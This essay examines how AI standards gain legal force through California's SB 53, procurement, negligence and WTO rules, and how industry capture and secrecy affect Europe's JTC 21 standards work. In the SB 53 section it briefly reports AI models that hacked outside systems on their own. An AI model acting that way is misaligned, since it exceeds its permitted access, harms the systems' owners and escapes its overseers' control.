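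Colorado's 2024 law also let the attorney general designate other frameworks, which is a better solution. If a public official has to approve each new edition, the law can keep up with the technology and voters know whom to blame. The official needs the time and expertise to read the new edition properly, as the Commission does when it reviews European standards.

### California's duty to disclose

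California's Senate Bill 53, signed into law on 29 September 2025, lets companies choose which standards to follow. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only the largest models reach (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to describe in it how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

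The law "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, pointed out that a company could lawfully announce that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. It could also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The group wants federal agencies to be able to set standards and hold companies to them.

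The criticism is right about the minimum, but SB 53 can make a voluntary standard binding on a developer that promises to follow it. Developers must "implement" and "comply with" their frameworks as well as publish them. If a developer states in its framework that it follows ISO/IEC 42001 and then stops the internal audits the standard requires, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The developer can change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

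This gives lawyers an incentive to write vaguely. A company that writes "our approach draws on ISO/IEC 42001" instead of "we follow ISO/IEC 42001" has made hardly any commitment that it could break. Even a clear breach may cost little, because a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough for the duty to apply.

In an early dispute over SB 53, a watchdog group alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by the way it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The model was the first that OpenAI rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The state would have to prove what OpenAI had committed to in a promise that OpenAI wrote itself.

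SB 53 also did not cover the first cases in which AI models hacked outside systems on their own, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Supporters see the law as a way to gather evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while government verifies their claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

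Verification needs someone competent to do it. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary system of independent organisations to assess AI models from 1 January 2027. Senator McNerney's office says these organisations will have to show they have appropriate expertise. They could be the checker that SB 53 lacks, but only for developers that choose to use them.

### Conditions in government contracts

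A government that cannot or will not regulate AI can still decide what to buy. If a hospital requires bidders to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company without one loses the sale, and no legislature has to act. Bidders must show that they qualify, but once the contract is signed, the hospital must show a breach before it can withhold payment or end the contract. In the United States, a supplier that lies about compliance to obtain federal money can owe three times the government's loss.

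In July 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". This is the best-known American condition for AI, and it does not use a technical standard. New contracts must require the supplier to pay for removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the model violated the principles. The White House issued guidance in December 2025 and told agencies to update their purchasing policies by March 2026.

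The duty and the sanction are clear here, but the requirement is not. Two officials could read the same answer about immigration and disagree about whether it is neutral, as the two auditors of the welding software disagreed about fairness. When the requirement is vague and the buyer can end the contract, a supplier has to guess what the buyer wants. A published test with fixed questions and a scoring method would protect suppliers from arbitrary decisions, though somebody would still have to decide what counts as neutral.

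Procurement also covers only what the buyer pays for, so a condition in a federal contract does not protect people whose landlord or bank uses a different model.

### Standards as evidence of reasonable care

A standard that no law or contract mentions can still matter in a negligence case. The claimant must prove that the company owed a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. The claimant can cite a standard the company ignored as evidence that it did not take reasonable care, and the company can cite one it followed as evidence that it did. In American courts, such evidence usually doesn't settle the question.

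The classic case concerned two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm off the US east coast. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews did not hear the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, and the defendant argued that it had followed industry practice. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand rejected the argument because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. His reasoning matters for AI standards because the AI industry helps to write them. If following a standard were a complete defence, companies could limit their own liability by agreeing on a weak one.

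Courts may soon have to apply these rules to AI developers. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, and two of the suit's ten counts are for negligence (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). The Florida Attorney General's complaint accuses the company of a "careless introduction of ChatGPT to Florida and the world". California followed in November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public.

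A court judging such claims needs some idea of what a careful developer does. A standard that requires a specific test before release would help whichever side the facts support. One that requires developers only to consider relevant risks would help OpenAI show that it had a procedure, but would give the court little basis for deciding whether the procedure was good enough.

An advantage of negligence law is that a judge or jury, rather than a committee, makes the final decision about what was reasonable. But it works only after someone has suffered harm, and the claimant must prove that the company's carelessness caused it. That is difficult when the company holds all the records of how it trained and tested its model.

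### How world trade rules favour international standards

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement) limits governments' choice of which product standards to make compulsory. Under Article 2.4, if a relevant international standard exists or is nearly finished, governments must use it as a basis for their own mandatory rules. Under Article 2.5, if a rule follows the international standard and pursues one of the aims named in the agreement, such as health or safety, other countries must presume that it does not restrict trade unnecessarily.

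Suppose a country requires AI diagnostic devices to pass its own accuracy test, although ISO and the IEC have published a different one. Another government whose manufacturers lose sales could complain to the WTO. The country could answer that the international standard would be an "ineffective or inappropriate" way of achieving a legitimate aim. The agreement gives climate, geography and fundamental technological problems as examples of reasons. If most of the data behind the international test came from patients unlike the country's own, the country would have a good argument.

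In 2002, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a country challenging a regulation must prove that the international standard would have achieved the regulation's aims. Peru proved this in its challenge to a European rule that reserved the name "sardines" for a species found mainly in European waters. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the Appellate Body ruled that a standard counts as international only if the organisation that sets it is open to all WTO members. ISO and the IEC should pass this test, but CEN and CENELEC would not, because their membership is European.

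Several features of the agreement leave room for national AI rules:

- It covers goods, so a diagnostic device falls under it, but a chatbot that people use over the internet is probably a service. The WTO's agreement on services has a much weaker provision on international standards.
- Government purchasing has separate rules.
- Its list of legitimate aims is open. Fundamental rights are not on it, but a government could argue that they belong there.
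- Article 2.4 applies only to mandatory rules. Voluntary European standards such as EN 18286 come under a separate code for standards bodies, which has a similar duty and similar exceptions.

The Commission's reasons for rejecting ISO/IEC 42001 fit these exceptions well, because it argued, in effect, that the standard would be an inappropriate means of achieving the AI Act's aims.

The WTO's sanctions are weak. Only governments can bring cases, and since the Appellate Body lost its quorum in 2019 and became unable to hear appeals, a losing government has often been able to block a ruling by appealing it. The agreement still influences officials who draft rules, because copying an international standard is the safest way to avoid a dispute. Governments that want stricter AI rules than their trading partners, and companies that want weaker ones, therefore have equally good reason to argue their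 case in SC 42 before the international text is final.

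## Industry capture: its meaning and the evidence

Companies that sell AI help write the standards they will have to meet, both in SC 42 and in JTC 21. Critics see this as capture, which means steering a rule-making process towards the interests of those it should constrain, at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971, when he argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and benefit from it most. But he was writing about government regulation. On a standards committee, companies take part openly and may argue for their own interests, so their presence does not by itself prove capture.

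### What would count as capture

Suppose a draft standard on bias says that providers of hiring software "shall" report how often the software wrongly rejects qualified applicants from each group. An engineer from a software company proposes changing "shall" to "should". Because "should" marks only a recommendation, a provider could then leave out the report and still claim to follow the standard.

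If the committee accepts her proposal, whether that is capture depends on why. She may have pointed out that providers rarely know which rejected applicants were qualified, because nobody tests the people the software turns away. An academic with no stake in the matter might find that convincing, and the committee would then be relying honestly on industry expertise. It would be capture if her company wanted to avoid publishing embarrassing figures, and the proposal passed because six colleagues spoke in support and the women's organisation that would have objected could not afford to attend.

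| | Meaning | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Companies take part in the drafting | A membership or attendance list |
| Numerical imbalance | Companies have many more members than other interests | A count of members by employer and, for consultants, by client |
| Honest reliance on expertise | The committee follows companies' advice because the advice is sound | Reasons and evidence that experts without a stake also accept |
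| Capture | Companies steer the text to their own advantage at the public's expense | Successive drafts, a record of who proposed each change, and a worse result for the public that good arguments do not explain |

A committee with an industry majority may escape capture if its companies want different things, but even a committee of academics may be captured if one company writes the draft and nobody else has time to read it closely. Capture does not require bad faith, since an engineer may sincerely believe her company's way of testing software is the best.

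### How companies gain influence

CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who write their standards, and the work takes a lot of time. According to ETUC, JTC 21's calendar for roughly the first ten weeks of 2026 included three days in Delft on bias and datasets, four days of review sessions on trustworthiness, a meeting on AI ethicists, five days in London on EN 18286 and a three-day plenary. These meetings add up to 16 days, not counting the time needed to read drafts and comments.

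A company with several experts can send a different one to each meeting. Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), draws on interviews with JTC 21 experts. It found that those from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money to take part at all.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* makes the fullest case that large technology companies have used these advantages to steer the standards. The investigation draws on public documents, social media and interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting. It reports that experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels, and that national standards bodies charge for membership. One interviewee from a non-profit organisation needed nine months to get access to the documents.

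A multinational can also join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to voice similar opinions, and said they turned out to "have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, said she had seen an expert defend a comment from another country's expert who worked for the same company.

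Having employees in several national delegations helps a company more in a working group than in a formal vote. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations, including Ireland's, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position. Even if three delegations did whatever Microsoft wanted, they could not block a draft in CEN unless they came from very populous countries. A working group has no such vote. Its convenor, who chairs it, judges whether the experts agree, and seven experts with similar views can sound like broad support.

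Consultants make it even harder to tell whose interests are being represented, because they need not declare which client is paying them. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several people on JTC 21. Some of the investigation's sources suggested that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where those companies have no office. Nobody has published a contract or payment that would confirm this, and an outsider would have difficulty finding one under the present rules.

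Companies also gain an advantage by supplying the first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who long took part in standard-setting, explained that a project often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on testing for bias, for example, can submit it. If the group builds on that text, the company will spend little to comply with the standard, and everyone else will have to argue for changes.

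The first draft may also come from ISO or the IEC. At the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international ones. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC texts. Seven of those texts had a named editor, and six of the editors worked for companies, including two at Microsoft and one at IBM. A consumer group that wants to influence such a text has to follow two committees instead of one.

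### Two counts of JTC 21

In late 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies and consultancies made up most of the JTC 21 members it could identify. A few months later, the committee's own survey appeared to show the opposite.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's inclusiveness survey |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Late 2024 | Spring 2025 |
| Method | LinkedIn searches and other online sources | Questionnaire to members and observers |
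| People covered | 143, when more than 200 experts were registered | 146 of 195 eligible |
| Result | 55% companies and consultancies, 16% academia and think tanks, 9% civil society | More than half civil society, public authorities, academics and independents |

In January 2025, the European Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later, in its reply to the Ombudsman, it cited the survey as showing that the other groups made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The membership may have changed a little between the two counts, because the Commission had been encouraging public authorities and civil society to join, but differences in method could explain the whole gap.

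The treatment of consultants is probably the most important difference. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped 54 people from companies with 24 from consultancies, for a total of 78. The other 65 were 23 people from academia and think tanks, 13 from civil society and 29 outside all these groups. A self-employed consultant can honestly call herself independent even if most of her income comes from a company that sells AI. If the same 143 people had answered the survey and seven of the consultants had described themselves as independent, the survey would have found a non-industry majority of 72, assuming it also counted the 65 as outside industry.

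Missing answers could also reverse the survey's result. The European Commission did not tell the Ombudsman how large the majority was, and a majority of the 146 respondents could be as small as 74. If only 74 respondents belonged to these groups, the groups would be a majority of all 195 people only if at least 24 of the 49 who did not respond also belonged to them. ETUC acknowledges that the results may not be representative.

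Each method may have overrepresented the largest group it found. Consultants have more reason than civil servants to mention JTC 21 online, because they sell their expertise and gain more from advertising it. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, saw no reason to assume that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention it. Similarly, a questionnaire about inclusiveness is likely to interest people from civil society more than engineers from large companies.

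Outsiders cannot check either count against a list of members and their employers. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and even the Commission says it has no official statistics. The European Ombudsman investigated this secrecy, but the inquiry did not end it.

A complete list would still not show how much each person influences the text. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people there kept track of the work and at most five wrote standards. Headcount is also a poor guide to the power of the largest technology companies. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives the investigation found worked for American corporations, which is about 13 people, roughly as many as came from civil society. If those companies dominate JTC 21, it is because they are more active and better prepared than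 the others.

### What happened to the drafts

The best-documented dispute in JTC 21 was over ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard. A Microsoft employee who had edited the standard in SC 42 was also its editor in JTC 21. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory about "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it as the AI Act's quality management standard. Other experts objected that it did not fit the Act. The committee eventually agreed to go through the standard line by line, keep what suited European law and write the rest itself.

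The companies therefore did not get the text they wanted, and the Commission later confirmed that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable. They may not have been attempting capture, because a company that sells worldwide has an ordinary reason to prefer one management system to two. Even so, the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies were causing such delays on purpose to keep the work at ISO and the IEC, but offered no direct evidence of a plan.

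JTC 21 also had to decide what "risk" means. The expert on both committees said that ISO's definition, which refers to an organisation's own objectives, would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights", and that nobody in SC 42 had challenged it before the European work began. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has made a similar criticism of international AI standards. The wider public interest prevailed in Europe, since prEN 18228 deals with risks to people.

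The definition of risk shows that a text can favour companies without being the result of capture. ISO already defined risk this way in its general guidance of 2009, long before the AI committee, SC 42, existed. SC 42 inherited a definition meant for managers. The companies on the committee had little reason to object, and the people who might have objected were mostly absent.

The same expert alleges more directly that lobbying by technology companies often kept SC 42's standards as recommendations, because "requirements cost industry a lot of money". If true, this is the change from "shall" to "should" on a large scale, and the clearest case of capture in AI standards so far. But the allegation rests on one anonymous witness, and no published drafts show a requirement before and after a company objected to it.

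Gornet offers another explanation for weak standards. She thinks standards bodies avoid hard value judgements by writing general texts that repeat the principles of earlier ethics charters. This fits what JTC 21's members told Galvagna, that they felt they had no right to define social norms. Vague clauses suit companies that want to avoid strict requirements, but a committee can write them without any pressure from companies.

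There is some evidence of influence in the other direction. The few civil society and independent experts in the working groups told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC publicly credited the consumer organisation ANEC with contributing to EN 18286. Neither statement identifies a clause that changed, so by the test applied to the companies, both are good evidence of participation but weaker evidence of influence. The national bodies' rejection of the first draft of EN 18286 is equally hard to interpret, because they may have found it too strict, too lenient or just badly written.

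The available evidence shows that large companies have better access than their critics and have tried to use it, but not that they captured EN 18286, the only AI Act standard the Commission has cited. Companies also had less to gain from weakening that standard, which covers internal procedures, than they have from weakening the unfinished drafts on bias and acceptable risk.

### Small companies are mostly absent too

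"Industry" covers companies with very different interests. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI in Europe, with between five and about 4,000 employees. They included the language-model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Only a small fraction took an active part in standard-setting. Most of the small and medium-sized providers said they did so "rarely" or "irregularly", mainly because they lacked money, staff and knowledge of the process. Several thought the process favoured larger corporations and described the discussions as "one-sided".

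Their compliance costs help explain why. Companies expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, and 10–20% of their founders' or managers' time on standards. A firm with fewer than 20 employees that struggles to pay for compliance is unlikely to also send someone to a committee for two years.

A large company can gain from a standard that is too demanding as well as from one that is too weak. One medical technology company told Kilian and colleagues that certification would cost more than €200,000. For a firm with annual revenue of €1 million, €200,000 is 20% of revenue; for one with €1 billion, it is 0.02%. If a committee adds paperwork that does little for safety, the added cost is negligible for the large company but may drive some of its competitors out of the market.

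The study is small, and its authors have interests of their own. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems, where Ebel also works, and Jäck works for an institute linked to the venture capital firm General Catalyst. They recommend later deadlines, fewer standards and public money for start-ups, among other things. They also assert that major American technology and consulting companies often make up most of a committee. Corporate Europe Observatory's count of JTC 21 does not support this. Of the 143 people it found, about 37 came from American corporations or from consultancies of any nationality. The interviews are more reliable on the narrower point that small firms rarely take part.

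Small firms and the public may both object when a multinational writes the first draft of a standard, but their interests can differ. A start-up that sells hiring software has as much reason as Microsoft to want a lenient standard on bias.

### Four funded organisations without a vote

EU law tries to correct the imbalance by funding four organisations to represent interests that would otherwise be weak. They may join the technical discussions, attend every stage and give a formal opinion (CEN-CENELEC, 2024), but they cannot vote. The European Commission gave the following figures and roles in its reply to the Ombudsman.

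| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group and co-chairs the task group on inclusiveness |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work without joining technical discussions |
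| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the task group on inclusiveness |

The posts carry influence because a convenor has a lot of say over when a group has reached consensus. SBS convenes the working group that produced EN 18286. This counts against the claim that a few technology giants control everything in JTC 21, though SBS does represent businesses. Other civil society organisations, such as Algorithm Audit and the children's rights group 5Rights, also take part.

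The four grants total only about €4.2 million a year and cover all European standards, from toys to heat pumps, as well as AI. At the €100,000 a year that companies in the Kilian study expected to pay for compliance staff, ETUC's grant would fund fewer than four people to work across all of these standards. The Commission says that EU funding offsets most of these organisations' participation costs. That may be true of their current work, but they could do more with more money.

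Individual experts can apply to StandICT.eu for grants, which have averaged roughly €8,000 per expert. Kilian and colleagues consider its budget too small and note that it does not specifically support small firms.

Only national bodies vote, so civil society also needs influence in each country, where it is often weaker than in JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society accounted for 4% of the members of the French AI committee and two of the 89 members of the British one. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. The European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) found that eight of the 14 member states that answered had no office or contact person to help small firms, civil society or academics take part in national standard-setting. A trade union can therefore persuade a JTC 21 working group to accept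 a proposal that national committees with no union member then reject.

CEN and CENELEC want "an appropriate balance of interests", according to their paper *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024). This goal is so vague that a committee with 9% civil society members and one with 30% could both claim to meet it.

### The case for industry's role

Company engineers have seen how AI systems fail in use, which tests can detect the failures and what the tests cost. A standards committee needs this knowledge, and without it might require a measurement that nobody can make. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argues in *Status and challenges in the standardization of high-risk requirements* (2024) that only people directly involved in developing the technology can write requirements that are practical and avoid over-regulation.

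There are also few people to replace them. JTC 21's chair and working group convenors told a plenary in 2024 that it was essential for new experts to join, ETUC reported at the time. The European Commission rejected applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21, because those rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems. It added that companies are the main users of the finished standards. A standard cannot protect people if companies ignore it because it is impractical.

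Companies' competing interests also offer some protection. A hospital supplier that builds on another company's language model wants the developer to disclose the model's weaknesses, which the developer may prefer to keep private. A testing company earns more from strict requirements than from loose ones. When such companies sit on the same committee, each has a reason to expose the others' self-serving proposals. This protection is much weaker on questions where they all gain from the same answer, such as how much the people affected by an AI system should be able to find out about it.

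Companies also do nothing improper by asking openly for what they want. Bitkom's *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards* called for a 24-month delay to the high-risk rules and for reusing existing industry practices "wherever possible". The EU's legislators could publicly weigh the request for a delay, and they granted part of it. The request to reuse industry practices went to the same process, but committees will mostly decide on it in meetings the public cannot follow.

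The argument from expertise is strong on questions of measurement. The engineer who wanted "should" instead of "shall" may well know better than anyone else in the room whether a provider can count wrongly rejected applicants. But her expertise does not help her decide how many wrong rejections are acceptable, and her employer has a financial interest in setting that number high.

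## Public access to standards and to their drafting

Suppose the engineer's proposal succeeded, and the finished standard on bias says only that providers "should" report how often their software wrongly rejects qualified applicants. A woman the software rejected would normally have to buy the standard to find this out. To learn that an earlier draft said "shall" and that the engineer's employer wanted the change, she would need the committee's working papers, which are not for sale. EU law now gives her a strong claim to read the standard once the Commission has cited it, but a much weaker claim to read the papers.

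### The ruling on toys and nickel

In 2018, two charities asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. Public.Resource.Org, an American group, puts legal texts online, and Right to Know, an Irish one, campaigns for open government. Three of the standards covered toys, including chemistry sets, and the fourth covered detecting nickel released from coated objects as they wear. The Commission refused under an exception in the EU's law on access to documents, which protects commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, upheld the refusal in 2021.

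On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal. It had already held in the James Elliott case that a cited harmonised standard is part of EU law. It now reasoned that the rule of law requires free access to EU law, because people need to know their rights and duties and to be able to check whether others obey the laws that protect them. The Court therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure.

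Harmonised standards are voluntary, but the Court held that the presumption of conformity gives them legal effects, and that proving compliance in any other way may be very difficult and expensive for a company. The rejected applicant has no duties under the standard on bias, but the AI Act protects her, so the Court's reasoning covers her as well as the provider.

The Court did not decide the charities' argument that harmonised standards cannot have copyright at all, because the public interest was enough to require disclosure. A person can therefore ask the Commission for a copy, but the ruling does not establish that they may post it on a website. The law on access to documents expressly preserves copyright limits on copying. The Court also did not order the Commission to publish every cited standard.

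The Commission can take a long time to answer a request for access to standards. The law gives it 15 working days, with an extension in exceptional cases. In one case, applicants first wrote to request a list of standards on 31 May 2024, less than three months after the ruling. Their lawyer had to ask for a review in November, and the Commission answered the following year (European Commission, 2025).

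In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission accepted that it has "an obligation to disclose standards that form part of EU law". No AI Act standard formed part of EU law at the time. The Commission cited EN 18286 in October, so anyone should now be able to get the text from the Commission for free.

### Why ISO and the IEC went to court

In late 2024, ISO and the IEC asked the General Court to annul a Commission decision to release harmonised standards based on their texts (Case T-631/24). They claim copyright in those texts, so the case raises the copyright question that the Court of Justice avoided in its 2024 ruling. The Commission still relied on that ruling when it wrote to the Ombudsman in February 2026, and the Ombudsman also relied on it in her April reply.

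The case matters for AI because JTC 21 takes some of its texts from SC 42. EN 18286, on quality management, is a European text, but the logging standard, prEN ISO/IEC 24970, is international. If the Commission cites the logging standard, it will be both part of EU law and a product that ISO and the IEC sell. If ISO and the IEC won the case, people might be able to read the quality management rules for free but have to pay for the logging rules. If they lost, they might become less willing to let Europeans adopt their texts.

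Sales bring in nearly half of each organisation's income. National bodies also depend on selling European standards. The experts who write the texts are unpaid, and CEN-CENELEC's copyright policy assigns CEN and CENELEC the right to exploit their contributions for the benefit of the national bodies. Critics can fairly object that the public is paying for volunteers' work, but someone still has to pay the staff who run committees, edit drafts and organise votes.

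If standards bodies lost their income from selling standards, they could charge experts more to take part in drafting. Standards would be cheaper to read, but the higher fees would hurt trade unions and small firms more than Microsoft. Public funding would avoid this, though taxpayers would pay for a service that mostly benefits companies.

It is unclear how much income standards organisations would lose if access were free. ASTM and two other American standards organisations sued Public.Resource.Org for posting standards that US rules had incorporated by reference. In 2023, a federal appeals court held that posting them non-commercially was fair use. The court noted that the publishers had produced no figures for lost sales, although the standards had been online for years.

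That evidence is only partly relevant to Europe. An American regulation usually names one edition, so publishers can sell later ones while the old edition circulates for free. In the EU, the cited edition is often the one companies currently need. A free copy of EN 18286 would compete with the editions that national bodies began selling this summer.

Since January 2023, IEEE has voluntarily given up some of these sales by letting people download several of its standards on AI ethics and governance free of charge, including IEEE 7000 on values in design and IEEE 7001 on transparency. ISO charges for its own edition of IEEE 7000, sold as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. IEEE can afford to offer free downloads partly because it also earns money from members, conferences and journals, and it still charges for most of its standards. It could end the programme, whereas a right under EU law does not depend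 on the publisher's choice.

### The complaint about JTC 21

On 12 May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts in JTC 21, which was writing the AI standards, and for the agendas and minutes of the working group drafting EN 18286. On 28 August, the Commission replied that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing who the experts worked for.

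The group had already complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July. It wanted the Commission to do four things:

- publish the affiliations of the experts
- make consultants declare their interests and the clients they represent
- make minutes and working documents public
- improve the balance of interests on the committees.

The requester could have asked the Commission to review its refusal and, if refused again, gone to the General Court. The Commission received no such request, so the dispute went to an Ombudsman, who can investigate and persuade but cannot order anyone to release a document.

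Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened her inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. She put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect several documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations.

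### What CEN and CENELEC keep confidential

CEN and CENELEC say that working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate on the standards. Under their code of conduct, experts should also not reveal who said something in a meeting, or whom that person works for, unless the official minutes include it or the person has agreed. An expert who heard the engineer argue for "should" could describe her argument to a journalist, but could not normally name her or her company.

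When a standard is drafted confidentially, an engineer may speak more frankly about her own product's failures because she knows that a competitor will not quote her in an advertisement. But confidentiality also protects her if she misrepresents what her company can measure, because outsiders who could correct her will not know what she claimed.

CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman that they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards. JTC 21 has a website and a LinkedIn group, and ETUC coordinates a free newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The newsletter helps readers follow which drafts have reached which stage, but it does not replace minutes, and its writers warn that it does not represent the official position of the bodies it covers.

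Some information about inclusiveness is hard to get. The Commission cited JTC 21's survey to show that industry was not in the majority, but the results are on an online platform that requires a login. The measures that the committee's task group proposed for making the process more inclusive also require a login to view.

### The Commission's case for refusing

The Commission's most basic defence was that it did not have the papers. This is convincing for the experts' affiliations, because the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It is less convincing for the minutes, because the Commission's own officials attend the meetings and it had told Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025 that participants received them. By February 2026, five officials in the unit that supervises the AI Act and a few colleagues elsewhere could open JTC 21's folders.

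EU law gives the public access to documents that an institution holds, which may not include files that officials can read on someone else's platform. But the Commission has a lot of control over what it holds. When Anjinho asked to inspect documents, the Commission obtained some of them from the standards bodies.

The Commission also argued that the 2024 ruling does not apply to drafts, because a draft gives no presumption of conformity and a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites the finished version. It took the same view of minutes, agendas and experts' contributions.

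This is a sound reading of the ruling. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that openness and transparency must apply to harmonised standards because those standards are part of EU law, but that argument does not easily extend to a text that may never become law. However, the Commission showed only that one kind of public interest is missing, and there may be others, such as influencing a rule before it takes effect. The European Ombudsman pointed out in April 2026 that the Court had not taken a position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants.

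A draft EU regulation has no legal effect either, yet in 2013 the Court of Justice upheld a judgment that the Council had been wrong to hide which governments had proposed particular amendments to one. The comparison is not exact, because governments answer to voters, while JTC 21's experts are private individuals and the committee is not a legislature. Still, the case shows that a text's lack of legal effect is not enough to justify secrecy about who wants to change it. The reasons for openness are also stronger for AI than for most products. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including fundamental rights in product-safety law "might appear as a new challenge".

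The Commission also argued that the law required it to withhold preparatory material because releasing it would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. This is plausible for a nearly finished draft, because some companies might use the draft instead of buying the standard, although national bodies already publish drafts for the public enquiry. An agenda or a list of employers cannot substitute for the standard, and the Commission did not explain how publishing either would reduce sales.

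Privacy is a better argument for withholding names, and the Commission had used it in its earlier reply to the group. In 2010, the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to remove some names from the minutes of a meeting about beer imports because the company that wanted them had not shown why it needed them. CEN and CENELEC could largely avoid this problem by naming organisations but not their employees. A self-employed consultant's identity would be harder to conceal, but she could agree to disclosure as a condition of joining.

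The Commission rejected the group's suggestion that JTC 21 have rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise it on new laws and policies. Experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission objected that this requirement would keep AI providers off JTC 21.

The objection is right about a ban on conflicts of interest, but Corporate Europe Observatory mainly wanted disclosure and balance. Under the Commission's own rules for expert groups, people who sit in a personal capacity must be independent, but companies can also be members and openly represent their own interests, and the Commission publishes their names. JTC 21 could do the same without excluding any engineers. The Commission's remaining concern was that publishing the committee's membership and documents might affect CEN and CENELEC's business model, an effect it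 said would need to be assessed.

### What the Ombudsman asked for

In her letter of 30 April, Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified in its reply how it monitors the work, but said that important issues about transparency remained. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for documents about the drafting.

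In her decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. According to her office's summary, she encouraged the Commission to "use the means at its disposal" to get the standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent, and suggested how to do so. Two days later, her office announced the outcome in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a headline that mentions the request but not the finding.

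The Ombudsman's finding of no maladministration means that the Commission did its job properly under the present rules, but those rules may still allow too much secrecy. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, so the Commission can decline to follow them.

In a future standardisation request, the Commission could require CEN and CENELEC to name their experts' employers and clients publicly, in addition to the regular reports they already have to send it. The standards bodies might refuse the request, but the Commission might then adopt common specifications instead of their standards. The Commission also pays some of the costs of writing the AI Act standards, and could attach conditions to its grants.

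EU legislators could also change the rules for every sector. The Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law on standard-setting, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), written for OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology. The Parliament and the Council can now use that regulation to require committees to publish their minutes or membership, instead of leaving this to the standards bodies' internal rules.

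### What outsiders could do with the information

Different documents would help the rejected applicant in different ways.

| Information | Who can see it now | What she could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft at public enquiry | Anyone, through a national body, usually for 12 weeks | Comment before the countries vote |
| Earlier drafts, comments and minutes | People and organisations working on the standard | Find out when and why a requirement changed |
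| Experts' employers and clients | No complete public list exists | Detect conflicts of interest |
| Cited standard | Buyers, and anyone who requests it from the Commission | Check a provider's claims or challenge the standard |

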